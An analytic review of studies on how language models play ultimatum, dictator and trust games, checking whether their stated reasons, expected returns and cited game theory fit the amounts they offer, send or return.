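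A single threshold for human responders also exaggerates how predictable people are. In the example at the start of this section, $4 is the best possible offer, yet the measure counts it as forgoing 20%. The choice of threshold matters even more for offers just below it. GPT-5 mini offered people about 18% on average when it played for itself. An 18% offer counts as a total loss if the threshold is 25%, but forgoes only about 9% if the threshold is 10%. Since people refuse less often when more money is at stake, 25% is probably too high for $10,000 even if it is reasonable for $10.

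Using the same threshold for human and AI proposers is easier to defend. *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes and Hanaki, 2024) found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, although they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

For AI responders, Araujo and Uhlig took the lowest acceptable offer to be the average minimum that the proposing model itself set as a responder in the same condition. This assumes that the model expects a responder like itself, although the prompt mentioned only another AI model. It also treats an average as a sharp cutoff. If a model sets its minimum at 0% in half of its answers and at 50% in the other half, the average is 25%, but an offer of 25% would be rejected half the time.

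A small difference between the average offer and the average minimum can change the result greatly. When GPT-5 mini advised a person facing an AI, its average offer and its average minimum as the responder were both around 1% of the pie. The measure still records a 96% loss, because it counts an offer slightly below the average minimum as a complete failure.

Missing responses may also skew the payoff analysis, which includes only 850 of DeepSeek's 1,450 offers and 700 of the smaller Llama model's 1,200. Araujo and Uhlig discarded incomplete answers and answers whose amounts did not add up. Most models had a limit of 200 tokens, so long explanations were more likely to be discarded than short ones.

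A more direct test would be to ask the model for its estimate of P(s) at each offer, then check whether its own offer maximizes the expected payoff under those estimates. This would distinguish a model that overestimates the risk of refusal from one that estimates it sensibly but has a goal other than money.

*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. Their offers ranged from 30% to 47%, without the extremes that the earlier models had produced. All five offered 4 to 25 points more to a person than to an AI. They still missed out on 25% to 63% of the feasible payoff. If both ranges are averages over the same games, the highest losses must include rejected offers, because a proposer whose offers are all accepted loses no more than the share it gives away. Even moderate offers can therefore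 produce large losses by this measure, because some of them fall below the assumed acceptance threshold.

### Removing the responder's veto

If acceptance risk raises a model's offers, the model should offer more in the ultimatum game than it gives in the dictator game. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) makes this comparison with ten models.

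The instructions were adapted from an experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in Northeast India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and a stake of 200,000 was added. The model was also told that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees. Each model was asked to return only a number and answered 150 times in every condition, for 3,000 answers in total. The table gives simple averages over the five stakes.

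| Model | Given in the dictator game | Offered in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

The first five models moved in the direction that acceptance risk predicts, although GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite at the highest stake. Two of the five are labelled Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1, but the identifiers in the paper's appendix correspond to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so their exact versions are uncertain.

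The size of the increase differed a lot between models. Opus gave almost nothing when the other player had no veto, so the threat of refusal could account for most of its ultimatum offer. GPT-5.1 gave a third of the money even without a veto. Its increase was about 30 points at 2,000 rupees but about 1 point at 200,000, so the threat of refusal could explain much of its offer at the lower stake and almost none at the higher one.

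The other five models gave more when the recipient could not refuse. No mixture of fairness and acceptance risk easily explains this, because a proposer willing to give half freely has no reason to offer less to someone who can refuse. Polachek and colleagues interpret the result as the models' failure to distinguish between the two games.

The instructions may partly explain the reversal. In both games, they stated that the smallest offer would earn the proposer the most. The ultimatum version explained this at greater length and added that a responder who wanted money should accept any positive amount. A model that tends to follow hints might therefore offer less in the ultimatum game. Repeating the games with shorter, neutral instructions would show how much of the reversal remains.

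Other results also suggest that the wording mattered. Both versions of the ultimatum prompt began with an instruction to respond as if human. Repeating this instruction near the end added no information about the responder, yet it raised Kimi's offers by about 30 points and Opus's by about 21, and lowered Sonnet's by about 7.

The stake had a less regular effect. In the original experiment, people's average offer fell from 24% at 20 rupees to 12% at 20,000. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its offers steadily as the stake increased. Nine of the ten models offered less when told that they already had money. Acceptance risk could explain this if a richer proposer minds losing the deal less. Andersen and colleagues found no significant wealth effect in people.

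Most of the models returned only a number, so the experiment tests whether their offers fit an acceptance-risk motive, not whether their stated reasons are faithful. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, which wrote reasoning text before its answer. In two examples that Polachek and colleagues reproduce, it had 20 rupees to divide and weighed the instruction's argument for a minimal offer against the chance that a person would refuse.

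The first example compares offers of 1 to 8 rupees and includes the claim that people often refuse less than 20%, or 4 rupees. The model then chooses 5 as safer. If accepted, an offer of 5 leaves it 15 rupees instead of 16, so the extra rupee increases the expected payoff only if it raises the chance of acceptance by more than a fifteenth, for example from 75% to just over 80%. The model makes the right kind of comparison but never estimates the chance of acceptance at either offer. In the second example, it switches between 1, 5, 8 and 10 before also choosing 5.

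DeepSeek-R1 offered 25% in both examples, which is not typical of its choices. Its most common ultimatum offer was 1 rupee, and its average at this stake was about 6%. The examples show that the model could write about acceptance risk at length, but not how often it did so before offering 1 rupee, or why the risk led to a higher offer only some of the time.

### The least a responder would accept

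Araujo and Uhlig also asked the same six models, as responders, for the lowest share they would accept, again with the reason before the number. The averages were 0.2% for GPT-5 mini, 10% for the larger Llama model, 12% for Gemma, 16% for DeepSeek, 36% for the smaller Llama model and 47% for Mistral.

The paper analyzes these thresholds in detail but quotes almost none of the responders' reasons. They can still be compared with what common reasons would imply. "Something is better than nothing" implies a minimum near zero at every stake, as GPT-5 mini chose. Wanting a fair share implies a constant percentage of the stake, which is never above half under the inequality-aversion function described earlier. Mistral's minimum did stay near half as the stake rose.

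DeepSeek, Gemma and the smaller Llama model lowered their minimum by about 5 to 7 points for each tenfold increase in the stake. Gu found that all five consumer chatbots also lowered their minimum as the stake grew. This pattern fits a responder who dislikes unfair offers but also considers the cost of refusing them, which is $2 for an offer of 20% of $10 and $2,000 for 20% of $10,000. A model that gives only "I want a fair share" as its reason would leave out the cost of refusing.

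A proposer's reasons can be checked against what the same model would accept as a responder. Playing for itself against another AI with $10 at stake, the larger Llama model offered about 92% but would accept as little as about 2%. The risk of refusal would explain this offer only if the model predicted that the other AI would demand far more than it did. GPT-5 mini was more consistent, with low offers and a minimum acceptable offer near zero.

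Instructions about personality can also affect proposers and responders differently. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (2025), Schwieren and colleagues gave 17 open-source models personality descriptions ranging from least to most selfish. The proportion of fair offers fell from 91% to 17% as the proposer became more selfish, but responders kept accepting 75% to 92% of offers. More selfish people, by contrast, refused more often. A model that expects another model to refuse offers as people do could therefore offer more than it needs to.

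Gu found that the chatbots' minimum also depended on who received the money, rising by 11 to 26 points when they acted for a person. "Something is better than nothing" cannot explain that increase, since it applies to a person's money at least as much as to a model's. A wish to bargain for more cannot explain it either, because the proposer makes its offer without seeing the minimum. In a single game, the higher minimum can only cost the person money, so the reason for it has to be something else, such as fairness or a refusal to be treated badly.

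## Reasons for sending and returning money in trust games

A sender in the trust game has to guess how much money will come back, much as an ultimatum proposer has to guess which offers the responder will accept. If a model's stated reason for sending money is a good expected return, and it gives a figure for that return, an observer can check the reason with simple arithmetic.

### The return that makes sending worthwhile

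If a sender with $10 passes x dollars and the receiver returns a share r of the tripled sum, the sender ends up with:

10 − x + 3rx = 10 + x(3r − 1)

The sender's net gain is x(3r − 1), where x is the amount sent and r is the share of the tripled amount that the receiver returns, so the sender profits only when r is above one third. A sender who passes $6 gains $3 if half of the resulting $18 comes back, and loses $1.50 if a quarter does.

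A sender who wants only money, and who expects the same share back at every amount, should send all $10 or nothing. The explanation "I expect half of it back, so I will send $5" is therefore incomplete without a further reason, such as a dislike of risk. A sender who wants the largest total for both players should send $10 whatever they expect back, because each dollar sent adds $2 to the total.

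People return barely enough to make sending worthwhile. At the average return of 37.2% in Johnson and Mislin's collection, a sender who passes $10, which is then tripled, gains $1.16, so expecting a slightly lower return can make keeping the money the better choice. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked 20 models what share a receiver would return in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. They showed each model five earlier exchanges, used its prediction to generate five new ones, and repeated this 30 times so that the predictions depended less on the starting examples and more on the model's own expectations. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns.

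GPT-4.1's average prediction also ranged from 29.8% to 44.7% depending on who the sender was. A sender who transferred $10 would lose about $1 at the bottom of that range and gain about $3.40 at the top.

### GPT-4's beliefs, desires and intentions

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, reports the models' reasons but gives no figures for them. GPT-4 and several older or smaller models played 53 personas, each with a name, age, job and background. The models had to write out their beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount.

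One GPT-4 persona wrote about the goodness of humanity and sent $10. Another, an analyst, hoped for reciprocity but noted that it knew nothing about the other player, and sent $5. Xie and colleagues take the match between the reasons and the amounts as evidence that the transfers were not random. But they picked just one high and one low transfer as examples, and neither excerpt includes the share the persona expected back. The analyst's reasons would justify $4 or $6 about as well as $5. Coding the reasons in every reply would better test whether the reasons predict the amount.

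Xie and colleagues also ran the game with no return possible. GPT-4's average transfer fell only from $6.90 to $6.30, so the hope of a return explains about 60 cents of it. That drop is about a quarter of the one Cox found in people. The stated reasons changed more noticeably. One persona wrote about putting faith in people when a return was possible, and one wrote about fairness and kindness when it was not. Someone who read only these reasons might have expected a much larger difference in the transfers.

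In another comparison, GPT-4 chose between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of a better outcome. When the outcome depended on another player, 72% of personas took the chance, but only 21% did when it depended on luck alone. The odds were the same, so the expected return cannot explain the gap. Xie and colleagues attribute it to a preference for trusting people, and they interpret a smaller gap in human experiments the same way.

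### Expected returns in numbers

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for its beliefs as well as its choices in a simplified trust game. If the sender doesn't invest, both players get 30 points. If the sender invests, the receiver can return money, which gives both players R points, or keep it all, which leaves the sender with S. Investing raises the sender's expected points if the sender thinks the chance of a return is above (30 − S)/(R − S). This threshold ranges from 20% to 50% across the six versions of the game.

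GPT-4o estimated the chance of a return at 60% to 66% and invested at least 94% of the time, so its investments fit its beliefs in every version. Lu and colleagues describe a disconnect between beliefs and actions, because GPT-4o returned money 95% of the time as the receiver but expected only 64% of others to do so. These results are consistent, though, because a player can expect others to be less generous than itself, and a sender's decision to invest depends on what the other player will do.

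The results still don't show that GPT-4o compared its belief with the threshold. Its belief was above the threshold in all six versions, so a model that always invested would have made the same choices. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini almost never invested, which also fits their tendency to expect little cooperation.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) found a clearer mismatch. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about the people who use AI assistants. Most users wanted to help others in the documents for the "prosocial" models, and to exploit others in the documents for the "antisocial" models. Each model had $10 to send, and in a separate request it predicted how much would come back if it sent everything. Any prediction above $10 is a reason to send, since the model would expect a profit.

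After seeing a record of ten generous exchanges by an AI-assistant user, both kinds of model predicted a return of about $15. The prosocial models sent about $8.60, but the antisocial ones sent only $3.70. By their own prediction, the antisocial models could expect to gain $5 by sending everything, but only about $1.85 from the amount they sent. The antisocial models sent $7.30 to someone with an equally generous record whom the prompt described only as a person.

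When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo, the predicted return and the amount sent even moved in opposite directions. With no record of the stranger, the antisocial version predicted a return of $13.20 and sent $1.10. The prosocial version predicted slightly less, $12.60, but sent $3.40. Dislike of risk could explain why both versions held money back, but the antisocial version would have to dislike risk much more. The predictions were also for a transfer of $10, and a model might expect a smaller share back from a smaller transfer. Asking for a prediction at every amount would show whether it does.

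After ten exchanges in which the other player returned little, the antisocial Qwen models sent a person 8 cents. When a random device with the same record decided the return, they sent $7.19. "I don't expect to get much back" would explain the first amount but not the second, unless the models thought that a device's past returns were weak evidence of its next one. The prosocial models sent a person nothing after three such exchanges but $4.30 after ten, although the longer record was stronger evidence against sending.

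### Beliefs about who sends more

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, all from 2024, how traits such as age, education and openness affect trust. The models then played the sender as 50 personas with those traits.

For each trait, Mannekote and colleagues compared the model's predicted ranking of groups with the ranking by average transfer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the median match was between 0.4 and 0.5 when the question included the rules of the game. Adding the model's own stated beliefs to the role-playing prompt raised the match to 0.8 for the larger Llama and 1.0 for the smaller one, but lowered Gemma's to about zero. When the researchers supplied altered beliefs instead, the transfers matched those beliefs poorly. So a belief in the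 prompt can influence what a model sends, but not reliably.

These beliefs are not reasons for sending in the sense of the break-even condition, because a model might believe that open people send more without expecting any particular return. In a second experiment, the models forecast their own transfers to a receiver who always returned $1, $3 or $5, or everything available if that was less. The forecasts mostly became less accurate as the models forecast further ahead, from one round to six.

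That experiment could also have tested whether the transfers made sense for a selfish sender. When the receiver returns a fixed $5, sending $2 is enough to get it, and every further dollar is lost. A selfish sender should therefore never send more than $2 to any of these receivers. Mannekote and colleagues measured only whether a model did what it had predicted, so a model that predicted a wasteful transfer and then made it would get a perfect score.

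### A one-shot reason in a ten-round game

When the game is repeated, a small transfer can reveal what the receiver is like. Suppose the receiver has a 10% chance of being someone who always returns half and a 90% chance of being someone who returns nothing. The expected share returned is only 5%, so in a single round the sender should keep everything. With ten rounds, the sender can risk $1 in the first. If half comes back, sending $10 in each of the other nine rounds brings the total gain to $45.50. If nothing comes back, the sender stops and has lost $1. This strategy gains the sender $3.65 on average.

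Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, gave models this kind of problem. The receiver was a program that returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled money in each of ten rounds. The prompt included the number of rounds left, the fact that the receiver stayed the same throughout, and the average amounts the model had sent and received. It also described the model as a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant. The table shows how much three of the models earned under the "profit-maximizing" description, as a share of the highest possible earnings.

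| Model | Receiver returns 0% | Receiver returns 50% | Receiver returns 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| o1-mini | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 67% | 40% |

A sender who never sends anything earns $100 over ten rounds. The most a sender can earn with each of the three receivers is $100, $150 and $300, so never sending scores 100%, 67% and 33% of the maximum. o1-mini's scores match these exactly, and o3-mini's differ only for the third receiver.

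The OpenAI models' explanations fit this play but misdescribe the game. One refers to "this one-shot game" and concludes that the receiver will keep everything. The paper attributes this explanation to o1-mini in the main text and to o3-mini in the appendix. In a later round, o3-mini explains sending nothing by saying that no money has come back so far. But it had sent nothing for the receiver to return, so past rounds gave no evidence about the receiver. An observer could predict the next transfer from either explanation, even though neither is a good reason for it.

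The aim of making money doesn't explain the choice well either. Against the receiver who returned half, o3-mini earned about $147 as a "helpful" assistant but $100 as a "profit-maximizing" one. The label may have led it to follow the textbook argument about selfish players instead of choosing the most profitable play.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text was much longer and sometimes supported opposite choices. In one first-round example, it derived the one-third condition, recalled that people often return more than that, and sent $10. In another, it decided that each round probably involved a new and selfish receiver, and sent nothing. Each amount follows from the reasons just before it, but an observer could not have predicted from the prompt alone which argument R1 would settle on. In a later round, after a receiver had returned everything, R1 calculated that its earnings would be 10 + 2x and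 sent $10.

Li and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek plans ahead and considers the other player's thinking in a way that the OpenAI models do not. The earnings are evidence that the models play differently. Their texts are harder to compare, because the DeepSeek excerpts include its reasoning text, while the OpenAI excerpts are short explanations that end in an amount. The OpenAI models may have considered later rounds without mentioning them.

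The OpenAI models, by contrast, took too much risk. o3-mini sent its full $10 in every round to the receiver who returned nothing, and so earned nothing. In a later round, it explained that the receiver might still change. That reason would justify sending $10 no matter what the receiver had done before.

### Three reasons for returning money

Li, Mannekote, Kumar and their colleagues studied only senders, so they have no evidence about why models return money. Receivers move last, so in a one-shot game they need a reason other than their own earnings to return anything.

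Common reasons for returning money imply different amounts. The table assumes that the sender starts with $10 and the receiver with nothing.

| Reason | Amount returned | If $4 was sent | If $8 was sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We should end up with the same" | 2x − 5, but never below zero | $3 | $11 |
| "We should share the tripled money" | 1.5x | $6 | $12 |
| "I should pay back what you sent" | x | $4 | $8 |

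A receiver who wants equal payoffs returns $11 of the $24 received after a transfer of $8, leaving both players with $13. After a transfer of $4, the sender has $6 and the receiver has $12, so a return of $3 leaves both with $9. If the transfer is below $2.50, the sender is already ahead, and the receiver has no reason based on equality to return anything.

Equalizing is the least generous of the three rules when the transfer is $4, but not when it is $8. A model that explains its returns by equality should therefore return a larger share of larger transfers, while repaying and sharing both imply a constant share. A transfer of $5 is a poor test because equalizing and repaying both imply a return of $5, and so is a transfer of $10, where equalizing and sharing both imply $15.

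The rules also matter to the sender. The sender always profits if the receiver shares the tripled money, and breaks even if the receiver repays the transfer. If the receiver equalizes, the sender loses $1 by sending $4 but gains $3 by sending $8. Only transfers above $5 are profitable in that case, so "I will send a small amount to be safe" is a poor reason.

If the receiver also starts with $10, equality requires a return of 2x, which is $8 and $16 in the two examples. The other rules stay the same, and the three reasons then imply different amounts for every positive transfer.

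A receiver may also return money to repay the sender's trust, whatever rule they use to set the amount. If the experimenter makes the transfer instead of the sender, a receiver with this reason should return less, while one who wants equal payoffs should return just as much. People returned less when the experimenter made the transfer.

Lu and colleagues' simplified game cannot separate these reasons, because the receiver has only one way to return money. But GPT-4o was willing to give up between 10 and 40 points to return money, and did so at least 86% of the time in every version. People returned money between 18% and 51% of the time, most often when it meant giving up the fewest points.

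Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the receiver after it saw one earlier exchange. The expectations they had elicited from GPT-4.1 predicted its own returns slightly better than the human distribution did. GPT-4.1 therefore returned roughly what it expected receivers to return, but this doesn't show that the expectation caused the return.

### Returning money to keep future trust

A receiver's reason such as "I will return a good share so that you keep trusting me" makes sense only if the same players meet again or if others will learn what the receiver did. In a one-shot game with strangers, the sender makes no later decision that the return could influence.

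In a repeated trust game, even a selfish receiver can have a reason to return money. Suppose the receiver starts each round with nothing, and the sender passes $10, which is tripled to $30, in each of ten rounds but stops for good if less than $10 comes back. A receiver who keeps the first $30 ends up with $30, while one who returns $10 in each of the first nine rounds and keeps everything in the last ends up with $210.

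Receivers who return money to protect future trust should therefore return less in the last round, when there is none left to protect. Human play fits this prediction to some extent. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) cites an experiment by Cochard, Nguyen Van and Willinger in which sending and returns both rose over the rounds, and notes that trust often drops suddenly near the end. But if both players foresee the final round, this reason can disappear from earlier rounds too. In a ten-round game, a sender who expects nothing back in round ten sends nothing, which removes the receiver's reason to return money in round nine, and so on back to the start.

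*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared one-shot and repeated play. The
 study used the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024, so its results describe older versions of these chatbots. Both players started with 12 points, and the receiver could return any part of their total. In the repeated game, the same players met for six rounds. Each chatbot played both roles, and a single request covered many games, so earlier games could influence later ones.

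The next table shows the average share of their total that receivers returned in the one-shot game and in the first round of the repeated game. The human participants were 82 women from an earlier experiment.

| Receiver | One-shot game | Repeated game, first round |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17% | 34% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 32% | 51% |
| Claude and Bard | 23% to 27% | 17% to 21% |

Wanting to be trusted in later rounds can explain why people returned more in the repeated game, and perhaps why ChatGPT-4 did. It cannot explain Claude's and Bard's returns, which were no higher in the repeated game. Elsewhere, Ou and colleagues list Claude among the models that returned more in the repeated game, which is hard to reconcile with these first-round figures.

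The one-shot returns can't show which rule the chatbots followed, but they make it unlikely that the chatbots generally aimed for equal payoffs. Depending on the transfer, the receiver would have to return 33% to 50% of their total to equalize payoffs, 25% to 38% to split the tripled points evenly, and 17% to 25% to repay the amount sent.

A receiver who wants to reward trust should also return a larger share when the sender transfers more. In the repeated game, people returned about 3 percentage points more of their total when the sender's transfer rose by 10 points. Claude's increase was about 1 point, Bard's was 0.3, and ChatGPT-4 showed no reliable increase. Ou and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' responses to other players were random rather than stable. They inferred this from the choices and did not analyze stated reasons, so their results show which reasons would fit the chatbots'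 play but not which ones the chatbots would have given.

Xie and colleagues studied returns only in repeated games, with 16 pairs of GPT-4 players. In 14 pairs, the receiver usually returned more than the sender had sent, and in 14 the returned share stayed fairly stable from round to round. A motive of sharing the tripled money can explain the larger returns, but a motive of repaying exactly what was sent cannot. A wish to be trusted in later rounds could also explain a stable share, except in the last round.

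## Citing experiments and game theory as a reason

Some of the reasons models give draw on knowledge from outside the game. A model may name the game, report what people usually give, or cite an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. In two of the examples above, DeepSeek-R1 referred to which offers people refuse and how much money they return.

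### Three uses for the same figure

Suppose a model has $10 to divide in the ultimatum game and writes, "People usually offer about 40%, so I will offer $4." It may be using the figure to predict what the responder will accept, assuming that people offer 40% because lower offers tend to be rejected. It may be treating the usual offer as a norm, and so as the proper amount to offer whatever the responder would accept. Or it may have recognised a well-known experiment and given the answer that usually goes with it in training text.

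These uses imply different offers once the prompt supplies new figures. In the table, a model that offers $4 when the prompt contains no figures is given two reports in which the average offer and the lowest acceptable offer would move its offer in opposite directions.

| What the model uses the figure for | "People offer $4 on average, but responders accept anything from $1" | "People offer $1 on average, but responders refuse anything under $4" |
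|---|---|---|
| Predicting the responder | $1 | $4 |
| Justifying a norm | $4 | $1 |
| Recalling the expected answer | $4 | $4 |

In the dictator game, the recipient makes no decision, so the model has no response to predict. If it says that "people give about 28%", it can only be justifying a norm or repeating a familiar answer.

A norm can also be about what people approve of rather than what they do. A model following such a norm might still offer $4 after reading that the average offer was $1, and so appear to be reciting. Telling the model that people also approve of $1 offers would help distinguish following a norm from reciting.

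Reasons that cite an equilibrium can also be ambiguous. "The equilibrium is to offer the minimum" may be a prediction that the responder will accept one cent, a view about what a rational player ought to do, or the textbook answer. If the prompt says that this responder refuses anything under $4, the first two readings both support offering $4, so a model that still offers one cent is probably repeating the textbook answer.

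### How often models cite experiments or theory

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often models cite experiments or game theory as reasons in these games. Araujo and Uhlig say that a "non-negligible share" of the reasons in their ultimatum experiment contain explicit game-theory terms, but they give no number and no breakdown by model. Their prompts never named the ultimatum game, so a model that wrote about the subgame-perfect prediction had recognised the game's structure unaided. Many of these reasons also noted that the minimum offer depends on how finely the money can be divided and on whether a responder would accept an offer of zero. Game-theory courses teach both points, which the prompts did not mention.

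Affonso's dataset has far more text, with 545,691 replies and reasoning texts. Anthropic's models used "fairness" and "mutual benefit" two to three times as often as other companies' models. This difference in vocabulary is little evidence about citations, because a model can write "fairness" without referring to any experiment. The dataset is public, so a search for phrases such as "ultimatum game" or "studies show" would give a count of citations for each model.

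Published reasoning texts in which a model discusses what an experiment is for are also scarce. One clear example comes from a choice about waiting for money, not from a split. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) prints Qwen3-8B's reasoning text as it chooses between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. After a long passage about interest rates, the model writes that "maybe the question is testing the concept that receiving money sooner is better". This guess at the expected answer favours the $100, but the model immediately questions it and finally answers that it is indifferent. So a model can suggest what a question is testing without giving the answer that this implies.

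Models recognise games much more readily when someone asks them to. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the rules of a game in which two players earn points for choosing the same letter, and asked whether it resembled any existing theory, what to do after a success, and how play would develop. Most of the models identified a coordination game and knew the best move, although fewer predicted that a whole population would settle on one choice. Because the models were asked to look for a theory, their answers show what they can recognise, but not whether they think of it while playing.

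### Zero-sum games, tit-for-tat and Nash equilibria

Araujo and Uhlig found that models sometimes used game-theory terms loosely or wrongly. For example, some models described the ultimatum game as zero-sum when giving their reasons. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so the total never changes. In the ultimatum game, this is true only of how an accepted sum is divided, because a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Calling the whole game zero-sum leaves out this possible joint loss, which is the reason to worry about a refusal.

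Models also cited tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move. A proposer who makes a single offer has no previous move to copy. The prompts described only one offer but didn't rule out later meetings between the players, so a model may have imagined further rounds. Telling the model that the players will never meet again would test this reason, because an offer that depended on future rounds should then fall.

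Some models also claimed that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium. Araujo and Uhlig list this with the other misuses, but it is partly defensible. An offer of $9 can be part of a Nash equilibrium if the responder's strategy is to refuse anything less, because the proposer can then do no better and the responder cannot gain by changing strategy. Subgame perfection, a stricter standard, rules this out because a responder who wants money would accept $8. Even when the claim is correct, it gives no reason to choose $9 in particular, because the same argument works for $2 or $5.

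GPT-5 Nano makes a similar mistake in a prisoner's dilemma reply that Affonso prints. It mentions the opponent's "repeated mutual defections" and concludes that the dominant strategy is to defect. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does, so the opponent's record cannot be what makes defection dominant. The record in the prompt also had no round in which both players defected.

### Do the models copy the literature?

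Araujo and Uhlig consider whether models merely copy responses from published experiments, which they call "Parrot Mode". They write in a footnote that, judging by the models' reasons, this plays little to no role.

The reasons are weak evidence for that claim. A model can reproduce a familiar answer without mentioning where it comes from, and the 200-token limit on most models' answers left little room for references. Araujo and Uhlig's caution about the reliability of the reasons also applies to copying.

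Naming a source and knowing its result can be only loosely connected. In *EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark of economic findings, 19 models tried to identify published papers from descriptions of their findings. On average, the closed models got the title, an author and the journal all correct 22.7% of the time, and the open models 0.6%. Naming the paper had no consistent relationship with predicting the direction of its finding, and *EconCausal* notes that a model that cannot name a paper may still have absorbed its results.

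The offers themselves are better evidence. In most published experiments, people play against other people, so a model that copies those experiments should come closest to human results when it advises a person who is playing against another person. The table shows the offers in that condition, calculated by adding the coefficients of Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression.

| Model | Offer from $10 | Offer from $10,000 |
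|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 49% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 54% |

People most often offer half, and only DeepSeek comes close to that, or to the human average, at both stakes. Copying the human results cannot explain the offers of 70% and 85%, or why the larger Llama model offers a bigger share of $10,000 than of $10, since people, if anything, offer a smaller share of larger stakes. Across all the conditions, most models' offers also vary too much with the stake and the opponent to be one remembered figure.

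But a model could copy either the human average or the selfish solution, since the literature contains both. GPT-5 mini's offers are close to the selfish solution at both stakes. DeepSeek might retrieve the usual human offer when the prompt mentions a person and something nearer the selfish solution when a person faces an AI, which would still be copying. Araujo and Uhlig's results therefore count against one simple kind of copying, but "little to no role" is too strong for DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini's offers don't prove that it copies, though, because reasoning from the rules would also lead to the selfish solution.

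GPT-4o's choices suggest a similar switch between familiar answers. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that it gave away $50 of $100 in every dictator game and was willing to accept $1 in every ultimatum game. The model may have associated each role with a different textbook answer, since half is the usual fair answer and $1 is the usual selfish one. Average human giving is much lower than half, so the model was not copying it. Inequality aversion doesn't explain both choices either, because under the standard inequality-aversion function, a dictator who gives half would refuse anything under $25 as a responder.

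Wang and colleagues also replaced an open question with a list of amounts for four models, which changed their choices significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons. They mention that a list may activate memories of training text or let the model infer the purpose of the experiment. If it does activate memories, how much a model recalls could depend on the format of the question as well as on the game.

In the dictator game, most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested made offers centred on half the sum, so they were probably not copying the human average. One of the models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, became more generous as the sum grew, whereas human dictators tend to become less generous.

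Older evidence suggests familiarity matters more in some games than others. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) asked models from early 2024 to write out the instructions of two games, 100 times each. The models correctly reproduced the beauty contest, a much-studied guessing game, 75% to 100% of the time. They almost never reproduced the newer 11–20 game, in which each player requests between 11 and 20 shekels, receives that amount, and earns 20 more for requesting exactly one less than the other player. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, but most of the models Gao and colleagues tested reasoned less deeply than people in the 11–20 game. Memory of the beauty contest could explain this difference, though the two games also have different rules.

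Researchers can also test whether a model is recalling published results by using experiments too recent for it to have read. In *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo predicted results as an observer with 66% accuracy on 15 older papers and 60.2% on five newer ones. When it acted as a participant, it scored 47.9% on the older papers and 66.7% on the newer ones. Scores did not consistently drop on the newer papers, but five papers are too few to rule out a drop, and a new paper can report a very familiar pattern.

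### Telling a model how people play

The direct test would be to give a model true or false information about how people play the dictator, ultimatum or trust game on average, and measure how its choice changes. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to the original paper on the 11–20 game, which reports how people played. The models' requests became more like people's but remained significantly different. In another test, the researchers put three sample answers in the prompt, each with a line of reasoning. They gave some models the common human choices of 18, 19 and 20, and others the rare choices of 11, 12 and 13. The models' requests typically clustered around the samples in the prompt.

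This looks like recalling the expected answer, except that the answer comes from the prompt instead of training text. If a model had treated 11, 12 and 13 as equally likely choices by its opponent, it should have requested 20, which pays 20 for certain. Requesting 12 pays 12 plus a one-in-three chance of another 20, or about 18.7 on average. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that the models used the samples to work out what kind of answer the user wanted. A sentence about average play might have a smaller effect, because a statistic is a weaker hint than sample answers.

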